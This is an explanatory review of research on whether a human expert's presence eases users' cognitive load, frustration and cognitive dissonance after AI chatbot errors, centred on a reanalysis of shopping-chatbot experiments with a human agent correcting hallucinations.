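# Human experts and users' cognitive load and negative emotions when AI is wrong

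## The question and how load, emotion and expert presence are measured

AI systems such as chatbots and tutoring programs sometimes produce wrong answers. A user who gets one may have to check it against other sources and redo work, and may become frustrated, angry or anxious. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and marketing have begun to study whether a human expert can reduce this extra work and these negative emotions, but they often use the same terms to mean different things.

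A shopper wants a ¥420 microwave oven and asks the store's chatbot whether she can combine two discounts, ¥100 off any purchase over ¥400 and a 10% coupon. The chatbot says she can and quotes a final price of ¥279, but the platform allows only one of the discounts. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this exchange among the typical errors of shopping chatbots. If the shopper is alone, she probably finds out at the checkout, where the price is higher than she expected. She then has to work out whether she clicked the wrong thing, a coupon has expired or the chatbot was mistaken.

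If a human agent is also in the chat, the agent can apologise seconds after the wrong answer, explain that the shopper must choose one discount, and tell her to go by the price on the checkout page. She has still received a wrong answer, but she no longer has to find or diagnose the error. Is she also less annoyed, and if so, is that because of the agent or simply because she has the correct information?

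### Forms of expert presence and kinds of error

An expert, for this purpose, is a person with relevant skill or authority. Breaking into a chat is only one of the ways in which such a person can be present:

- Available on request: the user can call someone, through a help button or a raised hand, but hears nothing unless she does.
- Advising alongside the AI: the expert gives an opinion on the same question, and the user sees both.
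- Correcting afterwards: the AI answers first and the expert steps in once the answer has turned out to be wrong.
- Supervising unseen: the expert checks or edits the AI's output before it reaches the user, who may not know that anyone did.
- Delivering the output in person: the expert passes on what the AI produced, as a doctor does who tells a patient what a diagnostic program found.

These arrangements can't all work in the same way. An unseen supervisor can stop errors from reaching users, but can hardly reassure users who don't know the supervisor exists. If users of a supervised chatbot are calmer, it is most likely because they met fewer errors, which is prevention. Buffering, the effect at issue here, means that the same error does less harm. An expert on call might buffer an error even if the user never asks for help, because the user knows help is available.

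Chen and colleagues separate factual hallucinations, such as stating that a phone's 6.5-inch screen measures 6.7 inches, from faithfulness hallucinations, in which the output ignores the user's request or contradicts itself. In their example of a faithfulness hallucination, the AI recommends a polyester coat to a shopper who mentioned a polyester allergy four questions earlier. This distinction probably matters less for load and emotion than the severity of the errors, their frequency and whether the user notices them. Severity is what the user stands to lose, and frequency is the number of errors in a session. Experimenters can easily change both at once. In Chen and colleagues' rice-cooker chatbot experiments, one script contained two errors and the other six, and the additional errors were also of different types.

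Measured frustration depends partly on whether the user notices the AI's error. An unnoticed error causes no frustration at the time, even if it does damage later. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that participants who saw web search results beside a language model's answers rated the false content as less accurate, and thought worse of the model, than participants who didn't see them. An expert who points out an error could easily have the same effect. Users would then report more frustration because they were better informed, and the expert would look unhelpful in a study that recorded only feelings. Researchers therefore need to ask users whether they noticed the error, and when.

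### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, which briefly holds a small amount of information while a person thinks about it. The concept comes from cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists developed from the 1980s onwards. The usual account, as *The Application of Cognitive Load Theory* presents it, divides load into three parts.

Intrinsic load comes from how complex the material is relative to what the person already knows. For the shopper, that material includes a spending threshold, two discounts and the order in which they apply. Extraneous load comes from how the information reaches her, and it doesn't help her understand. A wrong answer plausibly adds extraneous load, since she has to hold both the chatbot's version and the checkout's version in mind and compare them. Germane load is the effort of learning, such as understanding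 how the platform's discounts work so that she doesn't have to ask next time.

Theorists no longer agree on how to treat germane load. *When arousal meets cognitive load* describes a shift towards treating it as a use of working memory rather than an added burden on it, and *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?* adopts a model with only intrinsic and extraneous load. The dispute matters for AI errors because a mistake can make a user think harder and learn something, and a single measure of total mental effort can't distinguish that from wasted effort. Expertise also affects load. *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies* explains that intrinsic and extraneous load add up, and prior knowledge lowers the intrinsic part. The same wrong answer may therefore overload a novice but hardly strain an expert.

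Some questionnaires measure each type of load separately. In *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, Klepsch and colleagues (2017) tested one questionnaire in which respondents rate each type of load after an introduction to the theory, and another in which they rate plain statements without any preparation. *Better together?* uses a 13-item scale on which people rate statements from 0 to 10. One item for extraneous load reads "The explanations and instructions in this activity were very unclear." The wording suits lessons, so anyone studying a chatbot would have to adapt it and check that it still works.

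### NASA-TLX and its overlap with emotion

Human-computer interaction researchers mostly use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) instead. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes how Hart and Staveland built it in the 1980s from 16 experiments that ranged from mental arithmetic to flight simulation. The index measures workload, which they defined as the burden on a person of achieving a particular level of performance. After a task, respondents rate six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, performance and frustration. In the original procedure, they also compare all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was chosen, from 0 to 5. Many researchers now skip this step and average the six ratings, a version known as the raw TLX.

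The frustration scale covers how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed" the respondent felt. The performance scale covers how successful she thinks she was and how satisfied she is with the result. A wrong AI answer can shift both without making her think any harder. Suppose it worsens both ratings by 30 points out of 100 and leaves the other four scales unchanged. The raw TLX then rises by 60/6, or 10 points. The weighted score could rise by as much as 18 points, because two scales can be chosen in at most 9 of the 15 pairwise comparisons that set the weights. Researchers might report this as an increase in cognitive load, even though only the user's mood and her opinion of the outcome changed.

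Hart and Staveland dropped a separate stress scale partly because they knew the scales overlapped, but they kept frustration to have some record of a task's psychological impact. In their data, the correlation between frustration and mental effort ranged from 0.38 in the flight simulations to 0.69 in manual tracking tasks, and the correlation between frustration and overall workload ranged from 0.33 to 0.70. The overlap is substantial but varies by task, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

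Frustration can also differ between groups with similar overall NASA-TLX scores. In an experiment reported in *Reducing Cognitive Load and Improving Warfighter Problem Solving With Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, people who worked with an assistant that had a visible virtual body gave about the same overall scores as people with no assistant, but reported more frustration. One participant complained that the assistant "kept repeating the same advice".

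The obvious remedy is to publish the six ratings as well as the total. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for using the full version, including the weights, because it shows more about where the workload comes from and places a reasonable burden on participants. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, are more sceptical of the instrument. In a sample of 75 conference papers, they found 22 different terms for what it measures, including cognitive load. In an experiment with 100 participants, they found little evidence that NASA-TLX agreed with a rival workload questionnaire, or that either one detected changes in task difficulty. They advise researchers who want to measure cognitive load to use a scale made for it, and they caution against treating the six ratings as separate dimensions of workload. The frustration rating is still worth having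 on its own here as a rough one-item measure of emotion, while the NASA-TLX total is best read as perceived workload.

### Measures from the body

Sensors avoid some of the problems of questionnaires, which people fill in after the event and may answer in ways that make them look good. The second problem could well get worse with an expert in the room, because a polite user may not want to offend them. Diarra, Theurel and Paty (2025), in *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, reviewed 35 studies of people in real or near-real work settings. Under heavier workload, pupils often widened, heart rate rose and the intervals between heartbeats became more regular. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) showed stronger theta waves over the front of the head and weaker alpha waves further back. But levels of the stress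 hormone cortisol in saliva showed no significant link to workload in the studies that measured it.

The autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and sweating, also responds to stress, so a racing pulse after a wrong answer could mean that the user is concentrating hard or that she is furious. EEG looks somewhat more specific. In construction research that Diarra and colleagues summarise, it predicted load with 72% accuracy, against 60% for pulse and skin measurements, and all the sensors together reached 86%. But that work used NASA-TLX ratings to help classify the signals, so its results are not a fully independent check on those ratings. For the shopper and her coupons, the most useful combination would probably be a load questionnaire, a separate emotion questionnaire and a simple behavioural record, such as the time she spends checking.

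### Emotion, dissonance and trust

Negative emotions need separate scales because a user can be angry without being anxious. General mood questionnaires separate tension, anger and confusion, but some cover the past week, which is far too long a period for measuring the reaction to one wrong answer. Chen and colleagues use a narrower measure that covers technical frustration, the annoyance people feel when technology blocks their progress towards a goal. Their participants rated four statements about it from 1 to 7 straight after the chat.

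*Psychological assessment of AI-based decision support systems* (Buschmeyer, Hatfield and Zenner, 2023) follows occupational psychology in using "psychological load" for a person's whole immediate reaction to work, including enjoyment and stress as well as mental overload. A finding about load in this sense may therefore be a finding about feelings. The paper's questionnaire separately measures properties of the system and its task, such as perceived accuracy, and the reaction these cause in the user, so a low accuracy rating does not prove distress.

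Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, here "this chatbot is reliable" and "this chatbot misled me". It is distinct from cognitive load. The shopper can feel dissonance without doing any extra work, and a person comparing five insurance policies has a heavy load without any conflict of belief. An expert's correction might save the shopper from checking the chatbot's answer but leave the dissonance unchanged, or increase it by confirming that the chatbot was wrong.

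Trust, by contrast, is an expectation about how the system will behave in future, and it affects whether the user follows its next answer. Less frustration is nearly always welcome, but users may be right to trust an unreliable chatbot less. If an expert soothes users so well that they go back to believing everything the chatbot outputs, the users feel better but are more exposed to its next error.

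### The design the question needs

To find out whether an expert reduces the harm of an AI error, researchers have to assign people at random to one of four conditions, in which the AI is either right or wrong and an expert is either present or absent. The table gives invented average frustration scores, from 0 to 100, for users with no expert and for users with each of three imaginary experts.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Rise due to the error |
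|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Pleasant expert | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Buffering expert | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Irritating expert | 45 | 60 | 15 |

The pleasant expert lowers frustration by 10 points both when the AI is wrong, from 60 to 50, and when it is right, because people enjoy the expert's company. The AI's error still raises frustration by 40 points, so this expert doesn't buffer its effect. The buffering expert reduces that increase from 40 points to 15, and the 25-point difference is the interaction. Only a study with all four combinations can estimate it. A study in which the AI is always wrong provides only the middle column of scores, where the pleasant expert also appears to help with the error.

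The irritating expert shows why the interaction isn't enough by itself. The interaction is again 25 points, but only because this expert annoys people whose AI was working well. Users who met an error are no better off than they would have been alone, so a reader has to look at the four averages as well as the test.

Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that workload ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a given rise in workload changes the score less near the ends of the scale than in the middle. If an expert made the task easier by the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, scores could fall to the flat end of the curve. The gap between them would then shrink, and the expert would falsely appear to buffer the effect of AI errors. An interaction between expert presence and AI correctness is therefore more convincing when it also appears in a measure other than ratings, such as checking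 time. Interactions are also harder to detect than simple differences. With equal groups and equal spread, the standard error of an interaction is about 1.4 times that of a comparison between two groups, so a study needs twice as many people for the same precision. A null result from a small experiment is therefore only weak evidence that there is no interaction.

If an expert who corrects the AI appears only after errors, the expert's presence and the AI's errors do not vary independently. In the right-answer condition, the expert must therefore also appear, perhaps to confirm the answers, and the AI must make no errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no error-free group, so their experiments compare fewer errors with more.

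Even a complete two-by-two design leaves the shopper's last question unanswered, because the agent supplies both a human presence and the correct information. To separate the effects of the two, researchers need another group in which the chatbot corrects itself in the same words the agent uses.

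## Why an expert might ease or add to the strain of an AI error

Theories differ on whether the agent's information or the agent's presence would help the shopper more, and some imply that the agent would add to her strain. Each theory proposes a chain of causes, and because these chains lead to different predictions, experiments can in principle distinguish between the theories.

### Taking over the checking

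A user who knows that an AI is sometimes wrong has to check every answer, because she can't tell in advance which ones are wrong. Checking uses up working memory and teaches her little about the subject. If an expert has already checked an answer, the user doesn't have to, which lowers her cognitive load.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner must supply to separate usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. They class this burden as a source of extraneous load, and its size depends on how much the quality of the output varies and who is responsible for checking it. A text that would be a heavy burden unchecked therefore becomes a light one once a tutor has verified it. The burden is heaviest for students who know least about the subject.

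In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants reported mental strain from processing AI output and repeatedly verifying it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that the effort of verification can exceed a researcher's capacity, especially outside their own field. Delay adds to the effort because sources and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct. An expert who checks early should therefore save the user more work than one who checks late.

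It is less certain that an expert removes the load. Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a UK university, where one half of the course came with AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides. A teaching assistant whom the students knew checked everything before release. The share of marks below the 60% grade boundary fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to what the other half of the course and the previous year's results would suggest. One student told an interviewer, "I could focus on understanding rather than fact-checking." But the comparison groups had no such materials, so the materials themselves, rather than the checking, could explain the better marks. The researchers also did not measure cognitive load.

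An expert who checks answers for users produces a buffering effect only if users would otherwise check mostly the answers that look suspicious, so that errors take them more effort than correct answers. If users would otherwise check every answer, the expert lowers their load by about the same amount whether the AI is right or wrong, as the "pleasant expert" does in the invented scores above.

### Removing the obstacle

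Chen and colleagues argue that technical frustration is a reaction to a blocked goal. If so, the shopper's frustration should ease once she has a price she can act on, whether it comes from an agent or from the chatbot correcting itself. An agent who apologises warmly but doesn't know the discount rules should leave her nearly as frustrated as before. Chen and colleagues also cite research on everyday recognition tasks in which AI errors made users curious, so an error may cause little frustration when nothing urgent depends on the answer.

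The user's frustration can also affect the expert. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied workers on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao who supervised an AI agent and took over chats from it. Takeovers preserved service quality when the software had flagged a problem beyond the AI's ability. They worked less well when it had flagged a customer's frustration, and in those chats the workers sent fewer messages and were slower to volunteer solutions. An angry customer may therefore get less help and stay angry because the problem remains. The researchers didn't randomly assign chats to the two kinds of takeover, though, so the frustrated customers may have had harder problems.

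### Control, company and shared responsibility

An expert on call might also ease the strain of an AI error without being asked for help, perhaps by giving the user a sense of control. According to *Implications of Social Support as a Self-Control Resource*, people with more social support tend to see stressful situations as more controllable. Support may keep them from seeing an event as stressful, help them cope with it, provide solutions or calm the brain directly.

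Researchers call a related effect social buffering. *Social buffering by siblings in childhood and adolescence* defines it as a reduction in a person's physiological response to an acute stressor when a social partner is present. Many experiments on social buffering use the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants give a speech to a panel as if in a job interview.

In *Social anxiety influences the stress-buffering potential of social presence*, Maffei, Scarpa and colleagues (2025) gave this test to 40 women, each with a silent companion who was either her romantic partner or a stranger. During the speech, average heart rate was 94 beats per minute in the women with partners and 103 in the women with strangers. Yet the women with partners reported more anxiety, scoring 57 compared with 45 on a scale from 20 to 80. Nobody faced the panel alone, so the experiment can't show how having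 company compares with having none.

An expert is usually more like a stranger than a partner to the user, so we might expect their presence to do little to buffer stress. However, Maffei and colleagues mention a suggestion that loved ones may give poor support because they have no experience of the stressor. An expert would have that experience, and so might give better support.

Responsibility matters most at work. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) draws on interviews with engineers who had to answer for code written by AI. Anxiety about accountability led them to verify, question and justify the output, which took more mental effort than they could comfortably sustain. One said of checking results line by line, "I'm accountable for it." An expert who formally signs off on the work should therefore ease both the anxiety and the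 load, while one who only comments on it probably helps much less because the user remains accountable.

### Reconciling two opinions

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) write that a person who receives advice has to evaluate it, weigh it against her own judgement and decide whether to act on it. They call this recurring effort "cognitive burden" and cite a study of hospital radiologists in which two of three departments found AI recommendations so demanding that they stopped using them. Having an adviser also means deciding whether to consult them.

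Their theory is about AI advisers, but it extends naturally to a human expert who advises alongside an AI. A user with only the AI has one pair of opinions to reconcile, her own and the AI's, while adding an expert makes three pairs. The extra pairs add little load when everyone agrees, as they mostly will when the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, a competent expert will contradict it, and the user has to work out which of them to believe. The expert would then add the most load after AI errors instead of buffering the user against them.

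A user can avoid this extra work by deferring to the expert, and a novice probably will. Deferring is harder for users who think of themselves as knowledgeable. Wolczynski and colleagues expect these users to feel more of the burden because they must keep deciding whether to accept advice that conflicts with their own confident view.

### Coordinating with another person

In *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues (2018) extended cognitive load theory to people who learn together. A group can divide a problem among its members' working memories, which gives it more capacity than any one member has. But the members also have to communicate, agree on a plan and keep track of one another, which adds load. Collaboration lowers a person's load only if it removes more load than coordination adds.

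The theory therefore predicts that an expert will help users with hard problems and hinder them on easy ones. If the agent can't see the earlier chat, the shopper has to describe the oven, the two discounts and the price the chatbot quoted. She might well solve the problem faster alone. The same effort could be worthwhile if she were comparing five insurance policies. Coordination should also take less effort when people have worked together before, know their roles or can talk much as they would face to face.

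*Better together?* tested the theory online with 85 participants, mostly students, who worked alone or in groups of three on video calls. They assigned imaginary students to rooms under various constraints. On the hard tasks, people in groups rated their mental effort at 4.6 out of 9, against 5.0 for people working alone. On the easy tasks, the ratings were 3.3 in groups and 3.1 alone. These small differences are in the predicted directions but could easily be due to chance. Performance contradicted the theory, because groups did better on the easy tasks and, if anything, slightly worse on the hard ones.

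Coordination may have used up whatever capacity the groups gained by sharing the work. The test was also weak, since it had fewer than the 151 participants the researchers had calculated they needed, and nobody in the groups was an expert.

### Being watched

Evaluation apprehension is a person's worry about how an observer will judge them. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* treats being observed and evaluated as itself a threat, and notes that social support in such situations sometimes has no effect or does harm.

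A user who has believed a wrong answer may feel foolish when an expert finds out. She then gives some of her attention to how she comes across, which adds to her cognitive load and her anxiety. A trainee whose supervisor reads the chat has much more to fear than a customer who will never meet the agent again. Socially anxious people should be affected most. Among the women with partners in Maffei and colleagues' experiment, those with higher social anxiety reported more stress.

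If being watched makes users uneasy all the time, the expert's presence adds strain even when the AI is right. If users mainly fear having a mistake exposed, the strain comes after an error, when they most need help. An expert who is available on request but can't see the screen would avoid much of this strain.

### Trust in the AI, the expert and the service

Trust repair means restoring damaged trust, often with an apology. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) describes three functions of an apology: comforting the injured person, reaffirming the standards that the offender broke, and giving information about what went wrong. Trust based on knowledge depends mainly on whether the other party seems able and honest, whereas emotional trust depends more on goodwill. An apology may restore one kind of trust without the other. In early research on apologies by robots and other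 machines, likeability recovered better than perceived intelligence.

An apology is more complicated when a human agent makes it for a chatbot, because the agent didn't make the mistake. The agent can show goodwill and offer a remedy, such as honouring the quoted price, but usually can't promise that the chatbot will improve. The shopper may then trust the agent more but the chatbot no more than before. If the agent explains the error, the shopper may reasonably trust the chatbot less. Her trust in the store could rise or fall, depending on whether she expects a human to catch the next mistake.

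Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied the reverse case, in which an AI could catch a human expert's errors, and measured trust in the expert and the AI separately. Their 157 participants planned a course schedule with a simulated human adviser, who in some conditions overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the condition, the adviser caught the error unaided, asked an AI to check the schedule, or had an AI monitoring automatically. Every final schedule was correct. The adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser, but trust in the AI didn't rise when it caught them.

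The implications for a human who corrects an AI are unclear. Perhaps people lose trust in whoever makes a mistake without gaining trust in whoever fixes it, in which case the shopper's agent would get no credit. Or perhaps people mainly judge the human they are dealing with, in which case the agent would get most of the credit or blame. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the adviser both made the error and dealt with the participants, so the results fit either explanation.

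Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) conclude from their review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, that past mistakes tend to count more heavily against AI advisers than against human ones. A student in Dang and Nguyen's study relied on AI materials without trusting the AI: "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Such trust is justified only if the expert checks the material properly, and Dang and Nguyen warn that a label saying an expert has verified it may keep reassuring students after the checks have become cursory.

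### Why dissonance may outlast the correction

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a human agent's correction weakened the effect of chatbot errors on frustration but had no detectable effect on dissonance. They suggest that the correction gave people the information they needed, but that people still knew the chatbot had misled them.

When the human agent gives the shopper the right price, she no longer has a reason to be frustrated, but her belief that the chatbot is reliable still conflicts with her belief that it misled her. To end the conflict, she has to change one of these beliefs, and her good opinion of the chatbot is probably easier to change. Her dissonance and her trust in the AI may therefore fall together. An agent who insists that the chatbot is normally excellent could prolong her discomfort.

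Older research on misinformation also gives reasons to doubt that a correction fully undoes the effects of an error. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) describes experiments in which people read that a waterworks had shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals, and then read that there was no evidence against the company. Many still blamed the company. A retraction can itself cause discomfort, especially when the false claim was welcome, as the false price of ¥279 was to the shopper. People may ignore the retraction to feel better.

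An expert's authority may not help much, since *Vaccination against misinformation* notes that people tend to believe misinformation over corrections, whatever the source of the correction. It finds that warning people before they encounter the false claim is more promising. If an expert warned the shopper that the chatbot often gets discounts wrong, she would believe less in its reliability, and an error would conflict less with that belief. These findings probably overstate the problem for her, though, because she can see the true price on the checkout page, while readers of a fictitious news report have nothing similar to consult.

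### Rival predictions

In every case in the table, the user sees the wrong answer and eventually notices the error. An expert who speaks before the error might say that the chatbot is unreliable on this topic or give the right answer in advance. Predictions marked "AI" come from research on AI, including research that borrows older concepts, while those marked "older" are carried over from psychology research that didn't involve AI. Many predictions in both groups have not yet been tested with human experts who correct an AI.

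| | Expert speaks before the error | Expert speaks after the error | Expert doesn't speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Lower, because the user has less to check (AI); or higher, because she must reconcile two opinions (AI) | Lower, because the expert finishes the checking (AI); or higher, if explaining the problem takes more effort than solving it (older) | High, because the user does all the checking (AI); higher still if a silent expert is watching (older) |
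| Frustration | Lower only if the expert also gives the right answer (AI); or lower simply because support is available (older) | Falls once the user can proceed (AI), but less if she is already angry (AI) | Lasts as long as the goal is blocked (AI) |
| Dissonance | Lower, because the user expects less of the AI (older) | Unchanged, because she still knows the AI misled her (AI); or higher, because the correction is itself unwelcome (older) | Begins when she notices the error and lasts until she changes one of her beliefs (older) |
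| Trust in the AI | Lower after a warning (older); or too high, if she takes the expert's involvement as a guarantee (AI) | Stays low, or falls further if the expert explains the error (older) | Falls more than trust in a human adviser would (AI) |
| Trust in the expert and the service | Higher, if she knows the expert (AI) | Higher, because the expert shows goodwill (older); or unchanged, because correcting an error earns no credit (AI, with roles reversed) | Trust in the service falls if nobody seems to be checking (older) |

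## Experiments where a human agent corrects a chatbot's errors

No experiment found so far combines the full two-by-two design with a measure of cognitive load. Most studies of reactions to AI errors involve only the user and the AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies in which people used AI for tasks such as choosing a car, looking up medical information or answering quiz questions. The studies mostly varied what the screen showed, such as warnings, source links, explanations or highlighting of doubtful words. None of them added a human expert, and they usually measured whether people relied on the AI's answer.

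Song and colleagues (2025) studied AI hallucinations in crisis self-rescue and tested whether advice from a human expert limits the harm to people's opinion of the AI service. Chen and colleagues drew on that design for their own scripts, and cite it for the claim that users keep their confidence in the service as a whole when a human corrects the AI's factual errors. Chen and colleagues' shopping experiments measure frustration and dissonance as well as opinions of the service, so they provide the most informative evidence on negative emotion.

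### The rice-cooker experiments

Chen and colleagues asked participants to imagine being a busy, single office worker who wants to eat healthily and is considering a rice cooker on Taobao. Participants first read a copy of the product page, which they could reopen at any time. They then had five minutes to read their tasks and ask a chatbot whether the capacity suited one person, how long quick cooking took, what the inner pot was made of, and which promotions applied. A program matched keywords in each question to a reply the researchers had written in advance.

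Everyone who asked all three questions got at least two false statements. The chatbot claimed that cooking took about 3 minutes and that the cooker came with a free blender worth ¥999, far more than the cooker itself. In the high-error groups, it made four more errors. For example, it gave the capacity as 16 litres instead of 1.6, described the cooker as huge but suitable for a small room, and said the ceramic coating was titanium-plated stainless steel.

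A randomly chosen half of the participants saw another message 2.5 seconds after the chatbot's answer about the pot and the promotions. It had its own avatar and seemed to come from a human customer service agent. The agent apologised for the algorithm's error, corrected the false information and told the shopper to rely on the final checkout page. The researchers had also written this message in advance, so no real agent took part. The other half of the participants saw only the chatbot.

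Participants then rated how much the chatbot had hallucinated on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the average rating was 5.50 after six errors and 2.39 after two. Participants who saw only two errors therefore tended to disagree that the chatbot was unreliable, perhaps because they missed the errors or thought them minor. The two-error groups are thus roughly comparable to users of a working chatbot, although the human agent still had errors to correct.

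The human agent doesn't seem to have made participants notice many more errors. In the second experiment, the association between the agent's presence and perceived hallucination was only 0.044, where 0 means none.

### Ratings of the service

The first experiment had 236 participants, who rated the quality of the chatbot's service from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| | Two errors | Six errors | Drop |
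|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 5.48 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| Agent | 5.77 | 3.87 | 1.90 |

Increasing the chatbot's errors from two to six lowered ratings by 2.75 points without the human agent and by 1.90 points with the agent, so the agent reduced the drop by 0.85 points, or about 31%. The agent raised ratings by 0.29 points after two errors and by 1.14 after six, whereas a merely pleasant agent would have raised both averages by the same amount.

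The evidence for this interaction in the first experiment is modest (F = 4.26, p = 0.040). The F statistic compares the variation a factor accounts for with the variation among people in the same group, and the p-value means that chance alone would produce an interaction at least this large about 4% of the time. The second experiment, with 364 participants, gave a much clearer result (F = 33.49, p < 0.001). In both experiments, Chen and colleagues excluded a few people, some of whom had failed to notice whether an agent was there. Such exclusions can bias a comparison, but the interactions remained significant when the researchers included everyone.

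The agent was still a poor substitute for a more accurate chatbot. The average rating was 3.87 after six errors and a full correction, compared with 5.48 after two errors and no correction. Reducing the errors from six to two raised the rating more than twice as much as the agent's correction did.

It is also unclear what participants were rating, because they saw the agent and the chatbot in the same chat window. Some may have rated the chatbot's service more highly because the agent was polite. A good rating also doesn't show that the user ended up with the right information. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate. Chen and colleagues measured opinions and feelings but didn't test whether participants knew the cooker's true capacity afterward.

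### Frustration and dissonance

The second experiment added scales for technical frustration and cognitive dissonance, with the dissonance scale adapted from research on addiction to social networking sites. The human agent weakened the effect of the extra errors on frustration (F = 9.38, p = 0.002) but did not detectably weaken their effect on dissonance (F = 0.16, p = 0.69).

Chen and colleagues report test statistics for these two outcomes, not the averages of the four groups, but the size of the buffering effect can be estimated from the statistics. If the four groups are about equal in size, the share of the errors' effect that the agent removed is

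2√Fᵢ / (√Fₑ + √Fᵢ),

where Fₑ is the F value for the number of errors and Fᵢ is the F value for the interaction. For the first experiment the formula gives 32%, close to the 31% from the averages themselves.

| Outcome | F for errors | F for interaction | Estimated share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service quality, first experiment | 120.34 | 4.26 | 32% |
| Service quality, second experiment | 563.40 | 33.49 | 39% |
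| Technical frustration | 787.25 | 9.38 | 20% |
| Cognitive dissonance | 624.98 | 0.16 | 3% |

The agent removed only about a fifth of the extra frustration that came with the four additional errors, even though they appeared within seconds, apologised and had every answer ready.

The agent's average effect on frustration (F = 9.11) was almost exactly as strong as the interaction. In a design with equal groups, this happens when the agent makes practically no difference at one of the two error levels. If the agent lowered frustration overall, as Chen and colleagues conclude, then it did so almost entirely among people who had encountered six errors, like the "buffering expert" in the invented scores above. The same F values would also fit an "irritating expert" who annoyed people after two errors and made no difference after six. This is unlikely, since people rated the service more highly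 when the agent appeared, but the four group averages would show which pattern occurred.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment leaves it uncertain whether frustration and dissonance respond differently. One effect can be significant and another non-significant without the two differing significantly from each other. In their statistical model, the interaction coefficient was −0.146 for frustration and −0.028 for dissonance. The difference is 0.118, with a standard error of about 0.10 if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The same comparison using the F values gives a difference of about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

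The result for dissonance is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.169 to 0.117, and the coefficient for the errors themselves is 0.671. The agent could therefore have reduced the errors' effect on dissonance by as much as a quarter, which is more than the estimated reduction for frustration, or increased it somewhat. The finding that a correction relieves frustration but not dissonance is plausible but needs testing in a larger experiment.

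If the difference is real, the agent's script may have contributed to it, because the agent admitted that the algorithm had made an error. Customers might have felt less dissonance, but also been less informed, if the agent had given the right capacity without mentioning the chatbot's mistake.

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study filled in the questionnaire immediately after the chat, so nobody knows whether their discomfort lasted an hour. The researchers at one point attribute the persistence of dissonance to deep-seated psychological defences that are very hard to change in the short term, but a weaker explanation would also fit their data. They also didn't measure participants' experience with AI chatbots, which may affect how much dissonance an error causes.

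### What the path model can and cannot prove

To find out why errors lower people's opinion of the service, Chen and colleagues also fitted a path model (a set of linked regressions) to the data from the second experiment. In the model, perceived hallucination raises frustration and dissonance, which in turn lower the quality rating. The coefficients are standardised, so they describe changes measured in standard deviations.

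Frustration and dissonance together account for about 67% of the total effect of perceived hallucination on quality ratings (−0.789). Perceived hallucination was associated with more frustration (0.749), and frustration with lower quality ratings (−0.410), so the indirect effect through frustration is 0.749 × −0.410 = −0.307. The indirect effect through dissonance is 0.671 × −0.328 = −0.220, and the remaining direct effect is −0.262. The researchers recalculated the model on 5,000 random resamples of their data, and the resulting confidence intervals for both indirect effects excluded zero.

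In this model, the agent's buffering of frustration has an effect size (f²) of only 0.010, below the 0.02 commonly considered a small effect. This measure divides the extra variation in frustration that the interaction explains by the variation that the whole model leaves unexplained. The low value is compatible with a 20% average reduction because f² reflects how much the interaction improves predictions of individual people's frustration, which varies for many other reasons. An average benefit of this size would matter to a platform with millions of chats, but an individual customer might not notice it.

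The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison of the groups because the researchers assigned the errors and the agent at random, but not frustration. Participants rated their frustration and the quality of the service in the same questionnaire, so a low opinion of the service may have led them to report more frustration. Harsh raters may also have answered more negatively on both scales. The two scales overlapped heavily, scoring 0.826 on an index for which Chen and colleagues treat 0.85 as the limit for telling two concepts apart. To show that frustration itself lowers ratings, researchers would have to change people's frustration by some other means while keeping the errors the same.

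Another problem with using perceived hallucination as the model's starting point is that, among people who read the same script, those who thought the chatbot less accurate were hardly more frustrated than the rest. Perceived hallucination and frustration correlated at 0.67 across all participants. The published F values imply that the script a participant received correlated at about 0.81 with perceived hallucination and about 0.82 with frustration. If the script were the only link between the two ratings, they would correlate at 0.81 × 0.82, or about 0.66. The scripts clearly caused frustration, but the model can't show which of their features did so. Possible causes include the number of errors and the absurdity of a 16-litre rice cooker for one person.

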